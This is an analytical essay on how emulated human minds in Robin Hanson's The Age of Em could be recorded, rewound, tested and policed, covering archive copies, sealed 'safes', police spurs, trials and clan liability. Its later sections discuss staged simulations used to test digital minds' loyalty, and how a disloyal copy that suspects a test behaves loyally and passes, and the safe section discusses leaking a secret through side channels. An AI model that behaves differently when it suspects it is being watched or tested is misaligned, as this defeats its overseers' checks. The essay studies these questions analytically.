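# Surveillance of Emulated Minds in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

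## What can be recorded, read and rewound in an em's life?

An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain closely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. A good enough model has the original person's memories and habits and behaves much as that person would, including in conversation and at work. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society in which ems do most of the work, and expects it to arrive within perhaps a century.

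Since an em is a computation, whoever controls the computer can save the em, copy it and restart it from a saved moment. But in Hanson's account, ems' minds are still hard to read, largely because neither humans nor ems understand how brains work.

Hanson teaches at George Mason University. He studied physics and philosophy before taking a doctorate in social science, and spent nine years as a research programmer. He bases his forecast on the assumption that emulations are cheap to make, then applies what physicists, engineers, economists and psychologists already agree on. He usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation, and where he needs a number he picks the likeliest value or one simple enough to reason with. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes his estimate that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and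 at least 10% without that condition. The reviewer still found the level of detail strange, given that the book spends two pages on how people of the far future might swear. The hardback appeared in June 2016 and a revised paperback in June 2018, with four new sections and 18% more text. The book's website has one set of chapter summaries for both editions.

Ems can run at different speeds. Hanson takes the typical em to be a "kilo-em", which runs at 1,000 times human speed and so experiences 1,000 seconds of subjective time in one second of clock time. The chapter *Scales* in the 2016 hardback explains why such speeds look feasible. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals in a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. Neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits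 switch about 10 billion times faster. A program that used 10,000 of those switching cycles for each neuron firing would still run a mind a million times faster than a human brain, if energy and cooling were cheap enough.

The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range. Hanson does not put it this way, but this means an hour of an em's experience costs about the same to run whether it takes an hour or four seconds. Rerunning part of an em's life quickly therefore costs about the same as rerunning it slowly.

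All the copies of one original human make up a clan, and about a thousand clans earn most of the wages. Those wages barely cover the hardware ems run on, so ems work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours in a subjective day, mostly in virtual offices. Spurs do much of this work. They are copies that exist for one short task and then end or retire to a much slower speed.

### Why having the file is not enough

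The science journalist Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, asked Hanson how engineers could emulate a brain that scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that they need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why this works at higher levels of organization. He noted that people only partly understand organs such as muscle, bone, eyes and ears, yet have built working replacements for many of them.

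Hanson assumes that people can model an em's brain cells without understanding how the cells work together to produce thoughts. In the book, this ignorance means that nobody can usefully reorganize an em's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. It should also limit mind reading, though this is an inference from Hanson's assumption. Suppose an engineer holds the complete file of an em who intends to resign on Friday. The file gives the state of every modelled cell, but the engineer doesn't know which pattern across those cells amounts to an intention to resign. The engineer can still start a copy and ask it, or wait and see what it does. Much of what anyone learns about an em's deeper thoughts has to come this way.

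It is unclear how long this ignorance would last. Ems would give brain scientists their first working human mind that they could stop, copy and probe at any point. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two by the clock, which a researcher running as a kilo-em would experience as one or two thousand years. He expects little change because the brain's design is so complex, and faster thinking may not help much with that kind of complexity. But the privacy of ems in this scenario depends heavily on that guess. If it is wrong, an em's file would become readable, along with every old copy that anyone had kept.

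### Recordings, copy histories and hidden company

Hanson writes that ems save audio-visual recordings of their lives. Such a recording can show what an em said and what was in front of it at the time, but not what it thought. In virtual reality, a recording made from one em's point of view is also poor evidence of what its companion saw, because two ems in the same room may see it differently. One may prefer other colours, lay labels and statistics over the objects, or look straight through a wall. Recorded facial expressions are unreliable evidence of feelings too, because ems manipulate their expressions to hide their feelings from outsiders.

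A recording also doesn't establish which em appears in it. Copying reads out an em's mental state as bits and loads them into other hardware, so the new em starts with exactly the same memories. Nobody can tell the two apart by asking about childhood or for a password the original learned before the split. Ems therefore want reliable records of their copy history, and in Hanson's account they can usually verify the identity of those they deal with. A good copy history would show that one em split off from another on a certain morning, along with forty others, but other records would be needed to show what those forty did afterwards.

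A register of copies would also be incomplete wherever someone had a motive to keep a copy out of it. Most ems fear mind theft, in which a thief steals a copy of their mental state and could torture it, enslave it or extract its secrets. No thief would register a stolen copy. Hanson's remarks on regulating copying suggest that such copies would be hard to find. He says strong worldwide limits would need strong surveillance, which he calls "hard to manage".

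Some ems do not appear in the default view of a virtual space, though a viewer can ask to see them. Hanson names spurs and retirees, the old ems who mostly live on at very slow speeds. The default presumably keeps the view from being too crowded in a world where most ems are short-lived copies. But an em who forgets to ask may speak in front of an audience it does not know about. Asking reveals that a hidden em is present, but not what that em has already heard.

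Ems can also learn something about the hardware that runs them. In *Stephenson's Em Fantasy*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects to a story that puts ems in a fantasy world and has them forget their past. He expects ems to remember their past, share many virtual worlds, and often notice where their computing hardware is and what its limits are. They could infer some of this from signal delay. By Hanson's figures, kilo-ems need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second. At 150 kilometres, the em would experience a one-second pause before each reply, and would know that its companion's brain was far away or that something was delaying the replies.

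### Archive copies and rewinding

An archive copy is a saved state of an em's whole mind, which someone can start again later from that moment. Hanson calculates that ems can afford to save one at least every 5 subjective minutes. At that rate, a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, would save 144 copies in a 12-hour subjective workday. The workday would last about 43 seconds of clock time, so all of it could be archived while a human supervisor stepped out for a minute, with a new copy saved about every 0.3 seconds.

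An affordable rate of saving copies does not imply that anyone would store them all. Hanson imagines subjective careers of about a century, which take about five weeks of clock time at the typical em speed. Saving copies at the affordable rate, day and night, would leave about 10.5 million from one such career.

Saved copies make it possible to rewind an em by starting an earlier copy to question it, see what it does, or put it in the place of a later version. In an example that is not Hanson's, an em who designs cooling pipes finishes the day convinced of a wrong figure for water pressure and cannot remember where the figure came from. To find out, its team starts the midday copy and asks whether it believes the figure. If it does, the team tries the mid-morning copy next, and if it does not, the mid-afternoon copy. Each answer halves the stretch left to search, so the team needs at most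 eight restarts to find the right five-minute interval among the 144. If each interview takes one subjective minute and the questioner is also a kilo-em, the inquiry takes about half a second. The audio-visual recording of those five minutes may then show the document or colleague that supplied the figure.

The search works only if the copies answer honestly and the belief, once formed, persisted. A restarted copy can refuse to answer, misremember or lie, as any person can. But unlike any human interrogator so far, the questioner can restart the same saved state and try another approach if the first fails, and the new copy will not know that anyone has asked before. The questioner could also place the copy in a sim, a simulated situation that it cannot tell from reality at the time. Ems in Hanson's world know this can happen and have to suspect that an unusual experience is a test.

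Rewinding is weaker for finding out what actually happened. A copy saved at ten o'clock has no record of what happened at five past. One can run it forward, but two identical copies stay identical only if they receive the same inputs and the emulation has no errors or random fluctuations, and Hanson expects emulation to be somewhat fault-prone. Without a record of everything the em saw and heard that morning, a rerun shows what it might well have done, which may be enough to judge its disposition but not to establish what it did.

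The other use is replacement. Hanson suggests that ems who become depressed or lovesick may be replaced by earlier versions, from before the trouble appeared, instead of being treated. This is quick and cheap for an employer, but the em loses whatever it learned in the meantime, and its colleagues remember weeks that it does not. Choosing the version is also difficult because low mood often comes on gradually. The halving search that finds a wrong number in eight steps has no clear boundary to look for, and a copy from too late a date may carry the beginnings of the same trouble. Going back further reduces that risk but erases more of the em's life.

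### Reading the surface of a mind

With both recordings and archive copies, an observer has to infer an em's feelings from behaviour. Hanson allows a more direct method. If matching areas of two ems' brains go into matching states of activation, each em could read the surface of the other's mind. This fits his assumption of ignorance about how brains work, because nobody has to decode the activity. The reader's own brain is in a similar state, and the reader can notice what that is like. This is presumably easiest between similar brains, such as those of copies from the same clan, though people of different clans share the same broad anatomy.

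Hanson claims only that the surface of an em's mind can be read. "Surface" most naturally means what is active at the moment, such as irritation at a remark or doubt about a plan, and excludes inactive memories and commitments. Someone reading a colleague's mind might sense unease and still have to ask the reason for it.

Hanson expects ems to be selective about who can read the surface of their minds. Members of a work team, who often come into being together and socialize mainly with each other, may give one another access, while software hides their feelings from outsiders. Ems would thus be more exposed to their teammates than any human colleague is now, and better masked from everyone else. An em could leave the surface of its mind open to its teammates all day and still keep something from them by never calling it to mind in their company.

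## How could an em's secrets be checked without being revealed?

Hanson describes arrangements in which a spur examines a secret in full and then ends, so that outsiders learn the result and little else. Spurs are short-lived copies who do most of the work in the em world. Hanson writes that they can ensure privacy in counselling, auditing and law enforcement, where someone normally has to look closely at private matters.

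### Hanson and Brin on the loss of privacy

Hanson wrote about privacy twenty years before the book came out, and he did not expect people to keep much of it. His essay *Privacy and Policy*, which is about humans, starts from Mark Miller's idea that as the technologies for protecting and invading privacy both improve, people will have much more privacy in some areas and much less in others. Hanson expects ordinary physical life to become less private. Cameras and microphones may spread until most casual gatherings of four or more people are recorded, with cheap transcripts. Online, encryption could let two people talk and pay each other untraceably, and people could do business under "nyms", electronic identities that outsiders cannot easily match to a real name.

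He doubts that most people would bother with nyms for most purposes. A virtual-reality doctor who works under one to avoid tax must not share a way of speaking, a favourite joke or even a pattern of sick days with the person behind it. People also want to discuss the books they buy and get credit under their own names for the reviews they write. He concludes that most people will have a lot less privacy overall. The essay doesn't discuss how copying would change this for ems. A thousand copies would share jokes and turns of phrase, so an em's style might reveal its clan without showing which member was speaking.

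The writer David Brin drew a bolder conclusion from the same trend. In Hanson's summary, cameras will soon be everywhere except in police stations, so the only choice left is whether to put them there too. Brin wants all powerful people exposed to criticism, and would rather make everyone's life mostly transparent than risk letting the powerful keep secrets. Hanson is inclined to agree about police stations, but he suggests holding the privacy of the powerful fixed and then asking how much privacy everyone else should have, which makes general openness look much less attractive.

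Hanson and Brin had argued about this in December 1996. In *Brin on Privacy* (1996), a message to an online discussion, Hanson defended Brin's view that a huge loss of privacy was inevitable, but asked why Brin treated some outcomes as fixed and others as open to choice. Brin answered that the powerful might still shield themselves from scrutiny, while ordinary people would be exposed whether they liked it or not. Hanson replied the same day that if the public could never watch the powerful, but could stop the powerful from watching them, the obvious demand would be for privacy. He offered to join Brin's crusade if Brin could show which things were open to change.

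Brin later gave part of an answer in *Can We Save Freedom by Hiding?*, where he argues that banning cameras is hopeless because they will become smaller than mosquitoes and more numerous than blades of grass. This supports his claim that ordinary people will be watched, but it fits less well with his fear that the powerful will escape being watched, unless they can afford defences that nobody else can.

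In *Privacy and Policy*, Hanson prefers small interventions and more freedom to experiment, and suggests giving people stronger ways to commit not to reveal information about themselves. Ems would have an unusually strong way to do this, since an em could let a copy learn a secret and then end that copy.

### What ends with a spur

In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says spurs last only a few hours, and in the book many of their tasks take about one subjective hour. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the original learns nothing from their work, which is a drawback when the task is designing a pump but useful when it is reading someone's private papers. An auditor could have a spur check a firm's accounts and report whether they balance, without ever learning who the firm's suppliers are.

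This works only if the spur ends. A spur that retires instead still knows what it read, and so does any archive copy that someone saved while it was reading.

### Two copies in a safe

Hanson's most careful version of the idea is in a blog post, *Bits Of Secrets*. He writes that secrets today are "lumpy" because it is hard to reveal one implication of a secret without revealing the rest. His example is a person who wants to keep an associate away from a party because one of the associate's exes will be there. Giving the reason would also reveal that the ex is in town and on good terms with the host. The person could say "trust me", but the associate may not trust them.

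If both are ems, they can settle it this way:

1. Someone copies both minds and places the copies together in an isolated computation, which the post calls a "box" and the book calls a "safe". They may have access to public information.
2. The first em's copy explains the whole reason to the associate's copy.
3. The associate's copy decides whether the reason is good enough and chooses "yes" or "no".
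4. The system erases everything in the safe, including both copies, and the two originals hear only the answer.

The associate has good reason to trust the answer because it comes from a mind with the same memories, tastes and suspicions. The answer shows that the associate would have found the explanation convincing. A persuasive liar could still get a "yes", particularly if the copies cannot check the story against outside sources, and the associate would have no memory of the conversation to look back on and notice the lie.

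Hanson notes that a safe could reveal more than its answer. Suggesting a safe is a clue that there is something to hide, and paying for one suggests that it matters. A request for unusual sources hints at the subject. If the safe also reported how confident the associate's copy was, or how long the conversation took, that copy could use the extra output to smuggle out parts of the secret. Computers often keep recently used material where they can reach it quickly, so an outsider could learn which public sources were used by testing which documents had become faster to open. Hanson therefore suggests a standard running time, unobservable access to a wide and standard set of sources, and one bit of output, a single yes-or-no answer.

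That bit can still leak part of the secret. Before the copying, the associate could decide to answer "yes" if the secret involves an ex and "no" otherwise, whether or not going to the party is a good idea. The associate's copy would remember this plan and could carry it out without mentioning it. The associate would then know whether the secret involves an ex, but would get no advice about the party. Hanson's post does not discuss this trick, and limiting the output to one bit only limits how much the associate can learn from each attempt.

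Repeated checks can together reveal a secret. Suppose, in an example that is not Hanson's, that an em afraid of mind theft keeps secret which of 1,048,576 hardware racks runs it. An insurer asks it to prove in a safe that its rack is not in a district that floods, a lender asks about another set of racks, and so on. No single answer identifies the rack, but each well-chosen question halves the number of possible racks, so twenty questions leave only one (2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576). If the questioners pool their answers, they can find the em's brain. To prevent this, someone would have to limit the number of safes that deal with the same secret, and would need a record of who had asked about what.

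Inside a safe, the first em's copy might also threaten the associate's copy by saying that its original has arranged to hurt the associate unless the answer is "yes". Hanson proposes adding an independent judge who is hard to hurt and who can make the safe return "void" if they suspect a threat. The judge would presumably need to watch for bribes too, since a promised reward could distort the answer. "Void" is a third possible output, and everyone outside would learn from it that the judge suspected something.

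To save money, Hanson suggests running only a small percentage of the safes and estimating the results of the rest with prediction markets, in which traders bet on what a safe would return. But a market price shows how confident traders are in a result, which is the sort of detail a safe is supposed to withhold. The price would be harmless if the traders knew nothing of the secret, but then it would also be a poor guide to what the secret would persuade someone of.

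Hanson imagines an em using a safe to show colleagues that a compromise is politically sound without naming its supporters, or to show investigators that the em holds no stolen goods. He also thinks safes would make self-deception easier, because an em could keep a fact out of its own mind and still act on it when it mattered. That might be useful to an em whose teammates can read the surface of its mind.

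### The police spur

A safe needs the cooperation of whoever holds the secret, but the police spur that Hanson describes in *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, may not. It is an isolated copy of a police officer that could look in detail at any private data. If it found no legal violation, it would reveal only that fact and then end. If it found one, it would report it. A spur looking for a stolen design could thus read an em's love letters, and what it learned from them would be lost when it ended.

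Ben Garfinkel made a related case for present-day surveillance in a talk at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco. He describes a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without tools, the officer can either open the bag and see everything in it or leave it shut and learn nothing. An accurate bomb-sniffing dog reveals only whether there is a bomb. The dog also makes the search easier to hold to account, because the bag's owner can watch it work and hear whether it barks. Hanson's police spur also limits what a search reveals, but it lacks this second advantage because the em whose files it reads gets no signal comparable to the bark.

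Garfinkel's other examples go further, because nobody reads the private data. Suppose one unknown person robs several banks. Police have traditionally collected the records of every phone near each bank, covering tens of thousands of people, and looked for a name that appears each time. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper showing how to find the names common to all the sets of records without seeing anything else in them. This uses secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own data hidden. The method suits exact questions, such as which names appear in three sets of records. A police spur could investigate vaguer questions, such as whether a set of letters amounts to a conspiracy, but it would have to read the letters.

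Searches that reveal less may also become far more common. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, points out that wiretaps and room bugs have long been available, but someone still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Similarly, *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* notes that if police reviewed everyone's phone records in the Los Angeles area after each murder, they would waste many hours on irrelevant people, an obstacle that cheap AI review removes. Ems would remove it too, because their labour is cheap and a police force could copy one good investigator as often as it liked. If the police can also tell the public that the innocent lose nothing, they have little reason to search only suspects.

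Innocent ems do lose privacy when the spurs wrongly flag them. In another example that is not Hanson's, police spurs search a million ems in a city, 100 of whom are guilty. The spurs find all 100 and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the innocent. That is about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent ems, so only about 9% of the roughly 1,100 flagged ems are guilty. The other 91% will probably have to let someone look through the private material that raised suspicion, and then explain it.

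A second search of the flagged ems would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of those in the first. With the same error rate, it would leave about one innocent em among the 100 guilty. But a fresh copy of the same officer, reading the same files, would tend to misread them in the same way. The second spur should therefore come from another clan, ideally one that thinks differently.

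Copying makes it easier to find out how often such mistakes happen. Garfinkel notes that it is hard to measure how often an individual officer's suspicions are right, whereas one piece of software used in many cases can have a known error rate. A police force could similarly test copies of the same saved officer on thousands of files whose contents the force already knew. It could publish the error rate before letting that officer read anyone's letters, though the rate would hold only for real files that resembled the tests.

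### Whom the searched em has to trust

Even an accurate police spur keeps private only the secrets that the law permits. If criticising the ruler were a crime, the spur would search for it as discreetly as for stolen goods. Hanson recognises a related danger in *Rules*. He expects em clans to form political coalitions even more effectively than families do, and says em law may have to try harder to keep these coalitions out of legal decisions. The choice of spur matters for the same reason. A spur from the suspect's own clan might find a violation and end without reporting it, and outsiders could not tell this from a search that found nothing.

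The em must also trust whoever runs the hardware to erase the spur. Garfinkel describes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic tool that can show the public that an agency followed an approved procedure without revealing the procedure's details. Such a proof could perhaps show that a safe ran the agreed program and returned one bit, but not that nobody copied the spur's memory while it was running, because copying bits leaves no mark on the originals. An outside inspector would have to watch the machine for that, and someone would have to monitor the inspector too.

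Appeals are harder to reconcile with secrecy. NYU Law's *Data Justice Act*, a set of present-day proposals, would let people contest automated findings before they face legal consequences, and would require the state to disclose to an accused person all the data it collected or used. An em could not cross-examine a spur that had reported a violation and then ended. The court could run an archived copy of the officer from before the search and see whether it reached the same conclusion, but only if someone had kept the private files unchanged. Or the police could pause a spur that found something and end it only after the appeal. Either way, the private information would be kept until the case ended, even for flagged ems who turned out to be innocent.

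### Is ending a spur killing it?

All these arrangements depend on ending copies of people, which many would call killing. The spur shares its original's past but has its own experiences from the moment of copying. If it wants to go on living, the survival of a very similar mind does not satisfy that wish. In the party example, the associate's copy learns why the party is a bad idea, gives its answer and stops running, while the original lives on and stays at home that evening.

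Hanson replies that ems do not see this as death. To them, a short-lived copy is "a part of them they choose not to remember". Similarly, sedated patients who talk through a medical procedure and recall nothing afterwards do not think anyone died. But the patient goes on living and loses only the memory, whereas nobody goes on from the copy's last moment. Most of the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

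Some people would side with Hanson's ems. In *What counts as death*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, the writer cares less about strict continuity than about life projects, relationships and future interactions with the world. A spur's original carries on nearly all of these. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) considers a conscious AI person who dies in a parachuting accident and returns from a five-month-old backup. He asks whether this is more like death or amnesia, and notes that it would seem much more like death if the last backup dated from age five. He suggests the answer may be a matter of degree. On that view, little is lost when a spur is ended after an hour in a safe, but much more is lost when one is ended after a subjective year investigating a clan's finances.

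Ems' own beliefs don't settle the matter either, because employers in Hanson's competitive world would mostly copy ems who are comfortable with ending. Wide agreement among ems would partly reflect who got copied. Consent matters more, since a spur remembers agreeing to the arrangement before the split, but the spur may still change its mind. In ordinary work, it could then retire at a very slow speed, which Hanson says is very cheap. A spur that had read another em's secrets could do so only in permanent isolation or with that em's permission.

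## How would records and tests change crime, trials and loyalty?

A thief who copies an em's mind can learn secrets the em has told nobody. In the first chapter's summary, Hanson writes that ems fear the death of their current copy much less than humans fear death, and instead fear mind theft.

Hanson's reasons include torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. The lost investment is mostly training. A clan may pay to train one em for subjective decades so that it can sell the work of many copies, and a thief who has the file can sell the same work without paying for the training.

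Hanson thinks enslaving ems would bring little profit, because wages are so close to the cost of running an em and a slave needs hardware too. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected a stronger incentive to pirate ems than there is to pirate any software today, because em labour would make up far more of a firm's costs than software does. The two views are compatible if most of the profit comes from the em's training, which the thief gets free.

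Hanson says ems would have many ways to avoid mind theft. Some ems would let anyone copy and run them, which would leave a thief little to sell but would not protect the copies from cruelty. The safety of other ems would depend largely on computer security. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that brain emulation looks comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in computing time, but destabilizing if computing time is easy to steal.

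Archive copies add to the danger because each one is a complete mind that a thief can run. Recent copies would give a court the best evidence of what an em knew last week, but they also hold its current secrets. Even a copy from ten years ago can work, suffer and reveal anything that still matters. An em can delete its old copies to keep them from thieves, but it then loses evidence that might clear its name. It can lock them away instead, but somebody has to guard them, and thieves will try to bribe or deceive the guard.

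### A trial with archive copies

In a hypothetical case, an em called Mara guards a vault of archive copies. At 14:00 subjective time, she releases a copy of an engineer named Tomas to a thief who calls and claims to represent Tomas's clan. Prosecutors say Mara took a bribe, but she says the caller fooled her.

Hanson writes in *Rules* that wider surveillance would make it easier to notice violations and identify the guilty. In Mara's case, the recordings show her opening the vault, and the copy records show which of the many Maras was on duty. Neither set of records shows whether she knew who the caller was.

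Hanson suggests using an archive copy from just before the event to infer the em's intent and knowledge. If the system saved Mara at 13:58, the court can start that copy and ask what it knows about the caller. The copy remembers any bribe Mara had agreed to by then. It has not heard of the theft or the trial, so it has had no time to prepare a defence. But a guard who took a bribe at noon would already have a reason to lie about it at 13:58.

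Hanson thinks that even shallow mindreading could give courts better ways to detect pain, intent and lies. One method he describes is to match the brain areas of two ems. Another is to study how activity in different parts of a mind correlates with what ems do and say they feel. A court could collect known lies and truths from willing members of Mara's clan, find the patterns of mental activity that accompany each, and look for those patterns in her 13:58 copy. The result might show that the copy was hiding something without showing what it was.

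This requires access to the em's internal state. Hanson says that without it, others can read an em less well than people read each other today, because humans involuntarily reveal their feelings through tone of voice, gaze and small muscle movements. A court that could see only Mara's virtual face would know less about her than a jury now knows about a human witness.

Hanson also mentions "spur split tests" for unconscious bias. He does not describe them in his summary, but the natural design is to split one em into two spurs, give them files that differ in a single detail, and compare their decisions. Mara's lawyers could ask for the judge to be split into 200 such pairs. In each pair, one spur would read that the accused is a Mara and the other that she belongs to the judge's own clan. If 120 of the first group voted to convict and only 90 of the second, the clan's name very probably affected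 the verdict, even if the judge believed otherwise. Nobody can run this test on a human judge, who would remember the first version of the file when reading the second.

### What a rerun copy proves

The court learns what Mara knew at 13:58 only from what a copy of her says or does in new circumstances, and the copy's answers depend partly on who asks and how.

It may therefore be better to test the copy than to question it. The court could replay the call in a sim, changing only the caller's credentials so that they have visibly expired. Suppose the court runs the 13:58 copy 100 times, and it releases the file in 90 of them. To see whether this points to a bribe, the court could run the same test on a copy from before the thief first contacted Mara. If that copy releases the file in 85 of 100 runs, she was careless with credentials all along, and the thief had no need to bribe her. If it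 does so in only 10, something changed her in between, perhaps money, or perhaps weeks of friendly conversation with a caller she had come to trust.

Reruns could also show whether an honest guard would have made the same mistake. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have believed, and Hanson notes that in the em world this person is likely to be an em. A court could have guards from other clans take the original call and count how many the caller fools.

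Reruns are much weaker evidence if Mara denies releasing the file. If 90 of 100 copies release it, that is a prediction about what she did, and a court that convicted on it alone would also convict the Maras who refused. Hanson notes that current rules of evidence exclude some statistical inferences about members of groups, and he thinks they exist partly to keep coalition politics out of court. Rerunning a defendant's own copies is far more accurate than inferring from, say, age or neighbourhood, but it is still an inference from what similar people do.

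Repeating an interrogation also makes a false confession more likely. Suppose an innocent copy has a 1% chance of falsely confessing in any one interrogation. If the police restart and question it 300 times, the chance of at least one false confession is about 95%. A court would need to see every run, including those in which the copy said nothing useful.

### A confession from a copy

*White Christmas*, a 2014 episode of the television series Black Mirror, depicts an interrogation of this kind. A murder suspect will not talk, so the police make a digital copy of his mind. The copy spends four years alone in a simulated cabin while only seconds pass for the police. An interrogator then enters the simulation, befriends the copy and leads it to believe the cabin is Hell, and the copy confesses. In *The Constitutional Grey in Black Mirror’s White Christmas*, John Robertson asks how any of this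 could be lawful under the US Constitution.

Taking the copy may have been an unlawful seizure under the Fourth Amendment, but Robertson sets this aside because the episode barely explains how the police got it. The police would not need to scan an em, because a copy would already be in a vault like Mara's. Taking that copy would resemble seizing stored records, except that the copy could object if someone ran it.

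The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves. Robertson says the defence could argue that the copy is part of the suspect's self or counts as his private papers. He finds both arguments compelling but doubts that the present Supreme Court would accept either. Courts already allow blood, voice and handwriting samples, reasoning that the incriminating information comes from the analysis and not from the sample. They could treat a copy the same way.

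If the copy is a different person from the defendant, the Sixth Amendment may give the defendant a right to confront it at trial. US courts have tended to require confrontation when a statement's main purpose is to accuse someone of a crime. Robertson points out the odd result that police deception might make the copy's statements easier to admit, since the copy did not know it was helping a prosecution. Robertson thinks a court would more probably treat the interrogator as the witness and the copy as a method of examining data. The interrogator would then have to appear at trial, because he intended to produce evidence.

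The argument that the copy is the suspect's own self looks stronger for ems. In the episode, the accused is human and the copy is software, whereas Mara and her 13:58 copy are the same kind of being and share every memory up to two minutes before the release. But if a court accepted this argument, it would have to give the copy Mara's right to silence, so Hanson's method would work only on copies willing to talk. If the court instead ruled that the copy was a different person, it could make the copy testify, but it would have to let Mara's lawyers question the copy and explain why an innocent third party should be started up, interrogated and ended.

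After the confession, the police in the episode leave the copy running in its cabin at 1,000 simulated years a minute. Robertson thinks the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment might protect the copy if judges let the meaning of "cruel" change with society, but almost certainly wouldn't if they ask what the founders had in mind. The copy runs at about 526 million times human speed, some 500 times as fast as the fastest ems Hanson considers plausible. On his figures, a thousand years of punishment would use about as much computing as a thousand years of work.

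### Clans that pay for their members

Suppose the court finds that Mara took the bribe. If she was a spur who ended with the working day, there is nobody left to punish. If she took the money at noon and split into forty copies at one o'clock, all forty remember taking it, though only one opened the vault. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg asks whether every copy would be to blame for what the original did before being copied.

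Hanson expects the law to hold clans liable for what their members do, so the court could make the Mara clan pay without deciding which Mara deserves the blame. Clans would regulate their members to protect the clan's reputation, and he thinks this would make ems fairly trustworthy. Liability would also give each clan a financial reason to watch its members closely, so much of the surveillance in an em's life might come from its own clan.

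Making clans pay for their members' crimes could make some crimes harder to prove. Sandberg points out that copies have privileged information about each other, which makes them obvious witnesses in a trial. Forty copies of Mara could testify about what happened at noon. But if their clan must pay when a member is convicted, each copy has a reason to keep quiet, and the clan may also control the archive copies that the court wants.

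In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a proposal for human law today, Hanson notes that ancient societies relied on clan liability, along with torture and slavery, and that modern societies have weaker clans and stronger governments. He calls prison "terribly inefficient" and proposes that everyone carry insurance to pay large fines. Clients could accept monitoring or limits on what they do in return for lower premiums. An em clan could take the insurer's place, with the advantage of knowing its members' habits from thousands of similar lives.

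Hanson expects that if em law becomes more efficient, it will rely less on prison and more on several unfamiliar legal tools. Legalized blackmail would let people profit from discovering wrongdoing, which would give them a reason to look for it. Negative liability would reward people for benefiting others, just as ordinary liability makes them pay for harming others. Prediction markets on verdicts could help the two sides settle before a trial.

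Hanson also expects gambled lawsuits, which he explained in *Double or Nothing Lawsuits* (1997). In his example, a neighbour's loud party does $50 of harm, too little to justify going to court. The victim can gamble the claim, with an even chance each time of doubling it or losing it. After ten wins, the claim is worth $51,200, enough to sue over. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, so the claim's average value stays at $50. But the neighbour now has a reason to settle early or keep the noise down.

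### Loyalty when anything might be a test

Sims could discourage betrayals that would never lead to a trial because nobody would notice them. In Hanson's account, ems agree to enter sims from time to time. Because they suspect that any unusual situation may be a sim, they are especially loyal and reliable in such situations. When someone offers Mara a bribe, she has to consider that the briber may work for her employer.

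The following numbers are illustrative and not Hanson's. Suppose an em that betrays someone gains 100 if the situation is real and loses 900 if it is a test. If a share *p* of such situations are tests, the average result of betraying is 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, or 100 − 1,000*p*. This is zero when *p* is 0.1, so an em no longer gains on average from betrayal once a tenth of such situations are tests.

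The example assumes that real betrayals go unpunished. If the employer caught one real betrayal in twenty, took back the gain and imposed the same penalty of 900, a real betrayal would be worth only 50 on average, and about 5% of situations would need to be tests. So surveillance and sims can partly replace each other.

The sims must also be convincing. An em that could spot 80% of the tests would behave well in those and betray its employer in some of the other situations. To keep it honest, about 36% of all such situations would have to be tests, so that tests still made up a tenth of the situations it did not recognize as tests. The em must also weigh the odds, or at least be cautious. An angry em may not care about the odds, and a spur that expects to end tonight has little to lose unless it cares what happens to its clan.

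Large temptations are harder to deter. If a betrayal gained 10,000 and the penalty stayed at 900, about 92% of apparent opportunities would have to be tests. But large opportunities are also rare, so employers can easily stage more tests than there are real chances. If a real chance to rob the vault comes once in 1,000 careers and employers stage one in every 100, ten out of eleven apparent chances are tests. This may be why Hanson expects tests to deter ems in unusual situations. Tests would do less to stop an em from stealing a little every day in ways that look routine.

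Cost limits how many tests anyone can stage. Hanson says that active, intelligent characters are usually too expensive for em virtual worlds, presumably because an em would have to play each one. A one-hour test of Mara with a briber and three colleagues would use five em-hours of computing. Hanson expects each sim to serve several purposes, so the same hour might also train her to deal with difficult callers. The expense depends partly on his assumption that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Software that could play a convincing briber would make such tests much cheaper, and today's language models can already hold that kind of conversation.

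Six years before the book, Shulman had proposed using psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of copies' software to learn where their loyalties lay. Whoever ran the tests could then make any number of copies from a saved state that had passed, and replace each after a short time, before its values drifted. Shulman's tests are meant to find loyal ems, while the sims in Hanson's book can also restrain disloyal ones. The two aims conflict, because a disloyal em that suspects it is being tested will behave loyally and pass. Mara's trial has the same problem, because a copy that suspects it is in a sim may check the expired credentials more carefully than she ever did.

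Hanson doubted that selecting for extreme loyalty would be worthwhile. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he replied that evolution has long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so pushing them further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He also argued that relying on brief copies of one em would greatly reduce innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what the copies learn in different jobs. Deterrence by sims avoids much of this loss because it leaves the em's mind unchanged except for what it expects to happen.

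The em's loyalties depend on who runs the tests. If Mara's employer tells her to destroy evidence, she may wonder whether the employer is testing her obedience or the police are testing her honesty. If she believes employers run most sims, obeying is the safe choice.

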